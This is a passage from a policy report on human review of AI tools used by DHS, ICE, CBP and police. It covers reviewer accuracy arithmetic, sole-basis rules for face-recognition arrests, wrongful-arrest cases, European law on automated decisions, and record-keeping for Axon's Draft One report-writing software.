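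Together with Howard's labels, these results suggest that "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name, because people can lean towards any answer they see before forming their own, including a colleague's. This supports the specimen clause's rule that hides each reviewer's decision from the other. It also means that replacing the software's first answer with a human one wouldn't solve the problem.

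An experiment cannot reproduce the conditions ICE officers work under, where a supervisor may reverse a decision to release someone. Officials who are careful with a hypothetical case may behave differently when a mistaken release can damage their career and a mistaken detention goes unnoticed.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. An agency can point to the reviewer when critics object to the software, and a front-line employee can be blamed for a mistake instead of the officials and vendors who chose the system.

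ICE's defence in New York closely fits his second claim, as does DHS's habit of citing human review when it decides a tool is not high-impact. Human review can have this legitimising effect even when reviewers do their work well, as long as nobody checks whether they do.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get democratic approval for both before it adopts the tool. He does not propose letting the software decide alone. Critics can fairly say that his approach would delay useful systems, and that an agency could write a justification as empty as a tick-box review. But a buyer can meet his demand for evidence by running a trial before signing or paying. That demand also allows for the fact that some reviews work.

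### When reviewers helped

The clearest case of human review correcting errors is the EU's air passenger system, where reviewers rejected at least five of every six automated matches. They had two advantages over Hua's participants. Most of the matches they saw were wrong, so they had good reason to look for errors. They could also check a match against other information, while someone comparing two photographs has little information beyond what the software has already used.

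Specialist skill also helps, as the facial examiners in the passport study showed. Mueller and colleagues also cite research in which a few participants achieved perfect scores with a system's help, while most did not. An agency could therefore test its staff and assign the best performers to review matches, since testing is a better way to choose reviewers than years in the job.

The order of work also matters. Howard and colleagues point to studies in which examiners and software judged the same faces separately and someone else combined the answers, with better results than either got alone. Hua's participants also answered before they saw the system's view, but they then combined the two answers themselves and did it badly. As well as having reviewers answer first, a contract should require the software to lock that answer and a fixed rule to settle disagreements, for example by sending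 them to a facial examiner.

The form of the system's output matters less. Mueller and colleagues showed some participants a similarity score and others only a verdict of match or mismatch. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more biased towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

### The arithmetic of review

A short formula shows when review improves on the tool. Let *a* be the share of the tool's outputs that are right, *r* the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, and *c* the share of wrong outputs that they fix. Then:

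accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 900 are right, so *a* is 0.90. Reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the right outputs, or 45, and correct 30% of the 100 wrong ones, or 30. That leaves 885 right outputs, so review has lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.885, even though reviewers were six times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one.

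Review raises accuracy only when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *ar*. So *r* must be less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, the limit shown in the last column of the table.

| Situation | *a* | *r* | *c* | After review | Limit on *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.033 |
| Same tool, reviewers spoil fewer right answers | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.033 |
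| Better tool, same reviewers as in the example | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.937 | 0.006 |
| Tool that is right one time in six, same reviewers | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.41 | None |
| Hua and colleagues' participants (estimate) | 0.923 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.022 |

The values in the last row are derived from the published results. Participants faced a wrong answer from the system 774 times, and in 138 of those cases (18%) they gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by about 40% in relative terms, which implies a drop from roughly 44% to 26%. So *c* is about 0.26, and *r* must be about 0.17 to produce the overall score of 78.9%. Even if these participants had caught every one of the system's errors, they would have scored only about 85%, because they rejected so many of its correct answers.

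The more accurate the tool, the fewer good outputs reviewers can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. In the third row, where 98% of outputs are right, reviewers who fix 30% of the errors reach that point when they spoil about six good outputs in a thousand. The research on rare mismatches suggests that *c* would probably fall as well, because reviewers would seldom see an error.

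Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally harmful in law enforcement. In the first example, suppose each output is a proposed face match. Review stops 30 false matches and loses 45 true ones. An agency that considers a false match more than one and a half times as harmful as a lost lead should still want the review. But 70 of the 925 matches that go forward are false, about one in thirteen compared with one in ten before review, so an officer who acts on a reviewed match still needs other evidence.

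### What to measure before relying on review

A buyer needs all three numbers, measured with its own staff and its own material. The vendor's accuracy figure is at best an estimate of *a*, often for clearer pictures, and does not measure *r* or *c*.

The override rate, which ICE used to judge its tool, cannot replace them. In the first example, reviewers override 7.5% of outputs, 45 right ones and 30 wrong ones. Reviewers who overrode 1% of the right outputs and 66% of the wrong ones would have the same override rate, but accuracy would rise to 0.957. CBP could add a count of rejections to its monthly Clearview report, but that count would not show whether the rejections were correct.

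To measure *r* and *c*, the agency can mix test cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary queue. The wrong matches among them should be lookalikes that the tool has confused. Mueller and colleagues note that people and software tend to have trouble with the same faces, so a test with obviously different people would greatly overstate the reviewers' accuracy. The software must delete each test case after the reviewer decides and before any officer can act on it.

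The precision of the estimate of *c* depends more on the number of wrong cases than on the size of the whole test. If an agency checks 200 ordinary outputs from a tool that is 90% accurate, only about 20 will be wrong. If reviewers fix six of those, the estimate is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. With 200 wrong cases and 60 fixed, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. Reviewers who see that many errors in a short trial may become unusually alert, so it is better to spread the test cases over several months. If the agency inserts test cases permanently, the extra alertness becomes a benefit.

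It should also record how well reviewers do without the tool. Hua's participants did much better with the system's help but still did worse than the system alone, so a buyer who made only one of those comparisons would draw the wrong conclusion. Separate results for blurred pictures and for different demographic groups are also worth recording, because a good average can hide a group for whom reviewers catch almost no errors.

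This kind of test is hard to apply to some tools. For a detention score, an agency can observe missed hearings only among the people it releases, so it cannot calculate *a* for the people it detains. It could instead have independent reviewers decide a sample of cases without seeing the score, and look at where and why they differ. A generated summary can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, so the agency would count individual errors instead of whole summaries. It could remove an important fact from some summaries, insert a false statement into others, and see how many of each kind of error caseworkers find. The face-matching experiments give little guidance on how many they would find.

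The contract can require the vendor to build software that accepts test cases, locks a reviewer's first answer before showing the tool's, and exports both answers with the correct one. The agency has to decide what result it would accept, preferably before it sees any results. If *r* is over the limit, the agency can give borderline cases to better reviewers or change how reviewers work. It should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, because a new version changes *a* and may make mistakes that the reviewers have never seen.

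## Rules against relying on AI alone

Reviewers approve some wrong matches. In the first example above, about one in thirteen of the matches that went forward was false. Many agencies therefore forbid officials to treat an AI output as the "sole basis" for an arrest or another serious step. Officials can comply with that rule by having any second ground, even a weak one. A stricter rule requires corroborating evidence that does not derive from the AI output. The difference matters most in face recognition, because a match can easily lead to further evidence that looks separate but depends on the same resemblance.

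### DHS Directive 139-08

DHS issued Directive 139-08, its general policy on using and buying AI, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The directive forbids staff to rely on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or the denial of government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. CDO Magazine's *6 AI Uses Prohibited for Homeland Security Employees* (2025) lists arrests, searches, seizures and citations as examples of law enforcement actions, and fines and injunctions as examples of civil enforcement actions.

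The ban applies more widely than OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI. It covers all DHS AI applications, including national security systems and those of the department's intelligence office, however DHS rates them. When DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, ICE no longer had to carry out the seven minimum practices for it, but its officers still could not arrest someone based on ELITE's output alone.

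However, the actions on the list come late in a case. A street stop probably counts, because US constitutional law treats it as a seizure, but choosing which neighbourhood to visit probably doesn't. Refusing a work permit looks like the denial of a benefit, but using software to move the application to a slower queue isn't a denial, even if the applicant loses a job while waiting.

The directive also addresses contracts. Edwards (2025) reports in *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* that technical requirements for AI purchases should address testing, risk management, transparency, performance and data ownership. DHS can use such terms to learn how often a tool is wrong. But the ban on relying on AI alone applies to the department's own staff, so a vendor is not in breach of contract when an officer violates it.

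DHS revised the directive in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, describes the revision as mostly in line with the 2025 version. DHS kept the ban on improper large-scale surveillance with minimal changes, and removed or edited language about equity and underserved communities. The article does not mention the sole-basis ban. That ban probably survived, since dropping it would have been a bigger change than most of those the article describes, but this is unconfirmed.

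### The power to waive any requirement

The revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. If the directive still bans relying on AI alone, that one official can waive the ban. DHS created the post in September 2023 and said its first holder would help ensure the responsible use of AI across the department (DHS, 2023).

The waiver has fewer conditions than two other exceptions that DHS has worked under: the waiver in OMB's M-25-21 and an emergency approval in the department's 2023 directive on face recognition, which HSToday quoted when DHS published it.

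| Exception | What it allows | Time limit | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 waiver | Skipping a minimum practice for one high-impact use | The chief AI officer must certify it again each year | OMB, within 30 days, and the public in summary |
| Emergency approval for face recognition (2023) | Starting a new use before the ordinary approval; the directive's other rules still apply | 30 days | The department's policy, privacy and civil rights offices |
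| Directive 139-08 waiver (2026) | Dropping any requirement, including a prohibition | None | Nobody outside the department |

The last row is based on what Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson. Bowman also objected that the privacy and civil rights offices do not review waivers independently.

A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told Wilkinson that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that met this condition. The condition is especially weak for the sole-basis ban, because the government-wide policy contains no such ban. OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but an officer arguably provides it by looking at a match before acting on that match alone. The Constitution sets a firmer limit, because no waiver can authorise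 an arrest without probable cause, the level of suspicion US officers need to arrest someone or get a warrant.

DHS could reasonably want some flexibility. A ban on denying benefits by AI alone might stop software from rejecting unsigned forms, even though a missing signature can be confirmed without a second source of evidence. But DHS could have written an exception for such checks or given each waiver an expiry date.

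An early test may come from a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026. According to Wilkinson, the services would let ICE monitor one million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. ICE said it would check whether any AI the company uses is consistent with the revised directive. If it found a conflict with the surveillance ban, the chief AI officer could waive the ban and ICE would not have to change the contract.

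### The face-recognition directive and CBP's own rules

Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, covers face recognition across DHS. It bars officers from using a match as the sole basis for a criminal or civil enforcement action. It also requires human examiners to check possible matches before anyone acts on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

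It is disputed whether the directive still applies. It was on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. The department's page for it is now labelled "archived content". Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that a DHS spokesperson described such removals as routine maintenance and said that they "do not represent a change in policy". But DHS could not confirm that the directive was still official policy when staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, asked. Their May 2025 report recommended that DHS put the directive back and affirm it, or issue an equivalent. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS had rescinded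 the directive by 14 February 2025.

Even if DHS did rescind it, the ban in 139-08 still covers face recognition, because face recognition is AI. The main loss would be the requirement that examiners check each match. Officers and courts also need to know which rules are in force, and a published text would establish that more reliably than a press office's denial.

The uncertainty affects Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-checking app. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match from the app as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even over a birth certificate. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025) also warned that agents apparently may rely on a match despite contrary evidence. A sole-basis ban does little to stop this, because it doesn't limit how much weight agents give the match. An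 agent could note that someone was standing outside a known worksite, add the match, disregard the birth certificate, and claim two grounds for the arrest.

The app's results give good reason for caution. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that agents scanned a woman in Oregon twice and the app returned a different wrong name each time.

AI cannot be the sole basis for a law enforcement action under the September 2025 AI directive of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to Fast Company's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*. Fast Company obtained the directive through a public records request. It reports that staff "should review and verify" AI-generated content before they share it or act on it. The directive also sets out how CBP reviews, approves and tracks AI, and the catalogue entry for U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) lists risk assessments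 and decisions about high-impact status. The directive has a procedure for handling reports of prohibited uses, but it has several workarounds. Fast Company questions whether and how CBP enforces it.

CBP adopted this ban itself, so a waiver of the DHS directive would not automatically remove it. A CBP analyst would need an exception under both the directive and the ban. ICE officers would be subject to a second ban like this only if ICE adopted its own directive.

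### Detroit's limits on photo line-ups

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police compared a still from the security video with a database of photographs, and one of the results was an old driving-licence picture of Robert Williams. The report on the search carried a prominent warning that a match was only a lead and not probable cause.

A detective then put the licence picture in a set of six photographs and showed the set to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video that the police had searched. Officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

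The line-up formally gave the police a second ground, so it would have satisfied a sole-basis rule. But it added almost nothing, because the contractor picked Williams for the same reason the software had, which was his resemblance to the man in the video.

In a later Detroit case, in 2023, the line-up did involve a real eyewitness. Software matched a woman filmed after a carjacking to an eight-year-old police photograph of Porcha Woodruff, and the victim picked that photograph from a line-up. Police arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. The victim had not described a pregnant woman, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. A victim's memory is separate from the software, but a victim shown a lookalike alongside five fillers will tend to pick the lookalike.

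Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to police policy. Two of the changes concern line-ups:

- Police may not hold a photo line-up on the strength of a face-recognition lead alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- Police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up pick.

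The first rule requires detectives to find other evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, before they show anyone the photograph, so they will drop many innocent lookalikes before a witness can pick them. The second rule prevents the police from counting one resemblance twice.

The settlement also requires training and an audit of every case since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. Its weak point is the phrase "independent and reliable", which detectives and prosecutors have to interpret case by case. For example, evidence that a person lives in Detroit is independent of the match but does little to confirm it, because hundreds of thousands of other people live there too.

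### State laws

A settlement binds only its parties. By the end of 2024, fifteen states had passed laws restricting police use of face recognition, according to a survey by Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Several of those laws directly address reliance on a match.

| State and year | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2021 | Police cannot use a match as the sole basis for probable cause |
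| Maine, 2021 | A match does not establish probable cause without other evidence |
| Alabama, 2022 | Police cannot use a match as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause |
| Virginia, 2022 | Police cannot cite a match in a sworn application for a search or arrest warrant |
| Maryland, 2024 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification; a court can count it only with additional, independently obtained evidence |

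Like the DHS directive, the laws of Washington, Maine and Alabama require something besides a facial recognition match but don't require it to be independent of the match. Detectives can therefore meet the requirement by adding a line-up pick, even one that depends on the match.

Virginia's law appears stricter because police must justify the warrant entirely with other evidence, but a witness's line-up pick counts as other evidence. A detective can describe the pick in the application and leave out the software match, as the law requires. The judge then reads that a witness identified the suspect but doesn't learn that software had selected the suspect for looking like the offender, so the identification seems much stronger than it otherwise would.

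Maryland comes closest to requiring corroboration. Its law also forbids police to tell a witness before a line-up that face recognition identified the suspect, which removes one source of pressure on the witness. But the law's phrase "independently obtained" could refer to how officers got the evidence rather than what the evidence depends on, so a prosecutor could argue that a properly run line-up meets the test because it is a separate procedure. Detroit's settlement rules out that argument by naming line-ups explicitly.

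All of these laws apply to state and local police. They do not restrict ICE or CBP officers who work in the same cities.

### Arrests that a sole-basis rule allowed

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert Williams, on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan two months earlier. The *New York Times* reported that software had returned six possible matches for a grainy camera still. Detectives put his picture in a line-up, and the victim picked him. She had described a man about five feet six inches tall and 160 pounds. Williams was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier, and his phone's location data placed him about twelve miles away. He spent two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

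New York police treat a face recognition match as a lead, not as probable cause. A spokesman told the newspaper that the department never makes an arrest solely on face recognition. Detectives complied with that rule here because they also had the line-up pick, but the man they arrested plainly didn't fit the victim's description.

A detective can also supply the second ground by judging the match by eye. In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Local reporters found that Fargo police had relied on a face-recognition lead. The detective looked at Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, then wrote that her facial features, body type and hair appeared to match the suspect's. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her bank records indicated that she had been in Tennessee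 at the time of the crimes. The detective could have asked for those records before seeking a warrant.

Departments also break their own rules. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the *Washington Post* examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by face recognition without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those arrests violated the departments' policies. The records don't show how common such arrests are nationally, because most departments disclose little about their searches, but they suggest that both the wording of the rules and compliance with them need attention.

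Froude stresses that an AI output influences the people who review it. This influence may help explain why the second look fails so often. Asking the same detective to look at the same face again is a poor way to check a match, however conscientious the detective is.

### What "solely" means in European law

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive governs how police handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to ban decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene.

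"Solely" in Article 11 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while "sole basis" in the DHS directive concerns whether the official had other evidence. An officer who studies a face match and makes an arrest with no other evidence would break the DHS rule, but Article 11 might not apply because a human made the decision. A system that automatically fined a driver after combining a camera image, a toll record and a phone location would still need a law to authorise it under Article 11, even though it used three sources of evidence.

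The AI Act has a rule closer to the American one. It covers police who use remote biometric identification after the event, for instance by running a face from recorded video against a database. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. The rule will apply from December 2027, along with other duties for high-risk systems. A parallel rule for live face recognition has applied since February 2025. Neither rule specifies what else the police must have, so a witness picking the suspect from a line-up could satisfy both.

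The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of "solely" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

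The judges were concerned that counting only the bank's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions because it did not make the decision, and the bank would escape them because its employee did. The ruling places the duty on whoever produces the score. In government purchases, that could be the vendor if it determines how and why it processes the data. A vendor that only follows the agency's instructions would have fewer duties.

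SCHUFA interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not cover police work against crime. The Law Enforcement Directive covers that work. Its Article 11 is worded similarly, so a court might read it the same way, but SCHUFA does not decide that question. The GDPR applies to much ordinary immigration work, such as decisions on residence permits. An immigration office that nearly always follows a score could therefore face a claim under SCHUFA, even if an official signs every letter.

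The "draws strongly" standard has an advantage over "sole basis" because outsiders can test it with data. By this standard, ICE officers before June 2017 probably drew strongly on their risk tool's recommendations to detain but not on its recommendations to release. But such patterns take months to appear, so an officer cannot apply the standard when deciding on a single arrest.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if it had "no meaningful human involvement". A purely formal signature does not count as meaningful involvement. But the test concerns the reviewer's part in the decision and does not require any evidence beyond the AI output.

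### What each kind of evidence adds

A hypothetical case shows how much the source of the second piece of evidence matters. Police compare a camera still of a thief with a database of photographs of one million people. At the setting they use, the software wrongly returns one innocent person in every 100,000, so the search produces 10 false candidates on average. There is a 50% chance that the thief is in the database, and the software finds him 90% of the time if he is, so the search produces an average of 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, true candidates.

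Across many such searches, the chance that a given candidate is the thief is:

0.45 / (10 + 0.45) = 0.043, or about 4%

This is low even though the software correctly excludes 99.999% of innocent people, because it compares the still with so many of them. Larger databases make the problem worse. Mobile Fortify draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At an error rate of one in 100,000 per image, searching 1.2 billion images would return about 12,000 false candidates. To get back to ten, an operator would have to make the error rate about 1,200 times lower, and the software would then miss more of the people it should find.

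To see what further evidence adds, it is easier to work with odds. The odds that a candidate is the thief are 0.45 to 10, or 0.045. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the person is guilty than if they are innocent:

new odds = 0.045 × *L*

chance of guilt = new odds / (1 + new odds)

Suppose the police find independent evidence that is 20 times more likely if the candidate is guilty than if he is innocent, such as a record placing his phone near the shop at the time of the theft. The odds then rise to 0.9, and the chance of guilt rises to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%.

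If the police instead hold a line-up, the witness would pick the real thief 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, so *L* is only 2. The odds rise to 0.09 and the chance of guilt to about 8%. A line-up can be much better evidence when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to looks. An innocent suspect who resembled the thief no more than the others in the line-up might be picked only 5% of the time, making *L* 12. The face search removes most of that value because it selects innocent people who look like the thief.

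| Evidence in addition to the match | *L* | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4% |
| Line-up pick of a lookalike | 2 | 8% |
| One independent piece | 20 | 47% |
| One independent piece and the line-up pick | 40 | 64% |
| Two independent pieces | 400 | 95% |
| Line-up pick, but the candidate's height is 20 times less likely if he is guilty | 0.1 | 0.4% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two phone records from the same faulty clock should count once. The last row resembles the arrest of Trevis Williams, where the police had a line-up pick and a large difference in height. In the example, the height difference outweighs the pick so much that the candidate is less likely to be guilty than with the match alone.

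These calculations apply to a search of a whole database. A passport gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph, so it has far fewer chances to produce a lookalike.

### Which wording the example supports

The next table shows how each wording would apply to an arrest in the example if it were a ban. OMB actually uses "a principal basis" only to decide which AI uses need safeguards.

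| Wording | Match alone (4%) | Match and line-up pick (8%) | Match and independent evidence (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output may not be the sole basis | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| No decision solely by automated means | Allowed if an officer decides | Allowed if an officer decides | Allowed if an officer decides |
| AI output may not be a principal basis | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
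| Independent corroboration required | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The sole-basis rule allows an arrest when the chance of error is about 92%. A principal-basis ban would prevent that arrest, but it would also prevent well-founded ones. In the example, the software is 90,000 times likelier to return the thief, if he is in the database, than any given innocent person (0.9 divided by 0.00001). Two independent pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by only 400, so the match would remain a principal basis for the arrest even at a 95% chance of guilt. The term "principal basis" works reasonably well for deciding which tools need testing and oversight, but it is a poor limit on individual arrests.

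The example supports requiring independent corroboration, provided that the rule defines "independent" by what the evidence depends on. Police will usually find the phone record because they used the match to decide whose phone to check. If the rule excluded everything that officers found after a match, they could hardly use matches at all. A more useful test is whether the evidence would probably look the same if the person were only a lookalike. A witness would probably still pick a lookalike from a line-up, and a detective comparing the photographs would probably still see a match. Police would be unlikely to find a lookalike's fingerprint at the scene or stolen goods in a lookalike's home. If the database consists of police photographs, a criminal record adds nothing, since every candidate has one.

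Police may object that when the only evidence of a crime is a face on a video, this rule could leave the case unsolved, which would harm the victims. But officers could still use the match to guide the investigation, and in the example the alternative is to arrest about eleven innocent people for every guilty one based on a line-up.

A single piece of corroboration is also a fairly low standard. In the example, it leaves the chance of guilt just under 50%, and US courts have declined to define probable cause as a percentage. An agency could require more corroboration before a dawn arrest at someone's home than before questioning them. Agencies should always require officers to record contrary evidence, but none of the four wordings does.

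A contract can build part of this duty into the software:

> (a) The System shall mark every match as a lead and shall not export it for use in an arrest or a warrant application until an officer enters at least one item of corroborating evidence. (b) Evidence that depends on the person's resemblance to the searched image, such as a line-up pick or a visual comparison, does not count. (c) The System shall require the officer to enter any known fact that makes the match less likely to be correct, including a difference in height, age or location. (d) The System shall send both entries to a supervisor named by the Agency and shall hold the export until the supervisor approves it.

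The software cannot verify that a phone record is real or detect whether the officer left out an unfavorable fact. The agency still needs an order that forbids the arrest itself, because an officer who sees the match on screen can act on it without exporting anything.

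## Records of AI output and AI-generated text

Months after an arrest, nobody can check whether an officer had independent evidence unless the agency kept what the software returned and what the officer did next. Much of that information exists only on the vendor's computers. If the agency didn't ask for it in the contract, the vendor may have deleted it or never stored it.

### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

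The agency has to save the original AI output when it is produced, because it may not be able to reproduce it later. Suppose border officers detain a man in March after a face match, and his lawyer questions the match in September. Running the search again won't settle the question, because the vendor may have updated the software and added millions of pictures since March, and the same photograph could return different faces. Software that generates text can also produce different text each time from the same recording.

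| Item | What it can show later | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, exactly as submitted | Whether the officer cropped or brightened the photograph | The vendor, if it hosts the search |
| Full output | Whether other candidates looked just as likely | The vendor |
| Confidence score, and the lowest score the system reports | Whether the match only just qualified | The vendor |
| Software version and database date | Which test results apply, and whether the version had a known fault | The vendor |
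| Reviewer's action and reasons | Who accepted the match, when and why | The reviewer, using a log that the vendor builds |
| Edits to generated text | Which statements the officer changed | The vendor |
| What officers did next | Whether they had other evidence | The agency |

Officers can't record a score that the screen doesn't show, so the contract has to require the vendor to supply the items that come from its system. The score is hard to interpret without the version number, because an update can change the scale so that the same pair of faces scores 90 instead of 94.

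### How Draft One writes a police report

Records of generated text matter most in police reports, which prosecutors use to decide on charges and which immigration judges may consider when deciding whether someone can stay. Axon, a company best known for Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first version. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

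1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio, software transcribes it, and the officer can request a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer picks the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The program analyses the transcript and asks for missing details, which the officer can type or dictate. The officer can also skip the recordings and have the program work from these notes alone.
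4. The program writes the narrative and leaves bracketed gaps where it lacks information.
5. The officer edits the text, fills the gaps and types their name under a statement that the report is accurate. The officer then submits it or pastes it into another company's records system.

Draft One uses only the speech in a recording, not the video. If a man silently raises his hands, the draft will omit the gesture unless someone mentions it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. The program also supports only English, so Axon tells officers who can translate to do so out loud, and Draft One uses their translation. A Spanish speaker's account would then reach the report in the officer's words, although the original would still be on the recording.

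Axon turns Draft One off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, but a department can turn it on. Departments can also have the program insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. Another optional setting requires officers to change a set share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word passage.

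### What Draft One kept in 2025 and what it can keep now

When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) investigated Draft One, Axon's program for drafting police reports, in July 2025, the program saved neither its first draft nor any later version. After an officer copied the text into the police report, the draft was lost once the officer closed the window. The log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the program had written. An Axon product manager had told a panel that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

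Some departments couldn't tell which reports had begun as AI drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period by searching for the words "Draft One", which it required in every such report. Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for the police in Frederick, Colorado, when they struggled to answer a records request. If the contract had given Frederick a right to that data, the police would not have had to ask for it.

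In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon responded that it had designed Draft One to "mirror the existing police narrative process", in which departments save only the final report. Another Axon executive pointed out that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processor draft, has two authors.

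EFF has the stronger argument, though a missing draft does less damage than a missing recording would, because anyone with the body-camera video can check whether a report is accurate. The draft helps show where a mistake came from. If a report wrongly says that a man threatened an officer, the department needs to know whether the officer or the software added the claim, because if the software did, other reports may contain the same kind of error. The cost of storage doesn't justify deleting drafts, since a 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes and 100,000 of them, about 300 megabytes, would fit on a cheap memory stick.

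In response to new laws, Axon added a setting in December 2025 that lets US departments keep Draft One's original draft. The setting is off by default and still doesn't keep everything an investigator would need. Administrators can now also export a department-wide list of Draft One use.

The main omission is the officer's notes. Axon stores the program's first draft but not what the officer typed or dictated before the program wrote it. Suppose a draft says a man reached for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The software may have invented it, or the officer may have put it in the notes. The audit trail would show only that the officer supplied notes, so a department couldn't tell which happened, even with the complete first draft.

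A department can also lose drafts through other settings. One option deletes each draft along with the video it came from. A department that keeps video for two years and reports for ten would lose its drafts eight years before its reports, and Axon warns departments in that position not to use the option. If a department seals part of an incident and redacts the narrative, Axon's records system deletes the original drafts unless someone has downloaded them.

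A department that keeps its reports in another company's system also has to match each draft to its report. Axon's export lets an administrator search for drafts by officer or recording, but by report number only for reports in Axon's own system. The department should have the vendor store the other system's report number with each draft. Otherwise, a clerk will have to match thousands of drafts by hand.

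### What California and Utah require departments to buy

California's SB 524, now Penal Code section 13663, prompted much of this change. When California enacted the law, EFF wrote that unless Axon changed the product, police would have to save drafts themselves or stop using it.

The original text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), covered every draft and required the program to keep an audit trail, a log of who used the AI and what material it used. The final law covers only the first draft and requires the police agency to keep the trail. According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly narrowed the audit trail and added limits on how vendors use the data. A vendor can therefore sell software that keeps no drafts or logs without breaking this law, but a department that uses it to write reports must keep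 them another way.

Utah's law, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025 and asks for much less.

| Subject | California | Utah | What to require from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names each AI program and includes a fixed sentence saying that AI wrote all or part of it | The record includes a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content | A notice that officers cannot delete |
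| Officer's confirmation | A signature verifying that the officer reviewed the report and that the facts are true and correct | A certification that the author read and reviewed it for accuracy | A signature screen with the state's wording |
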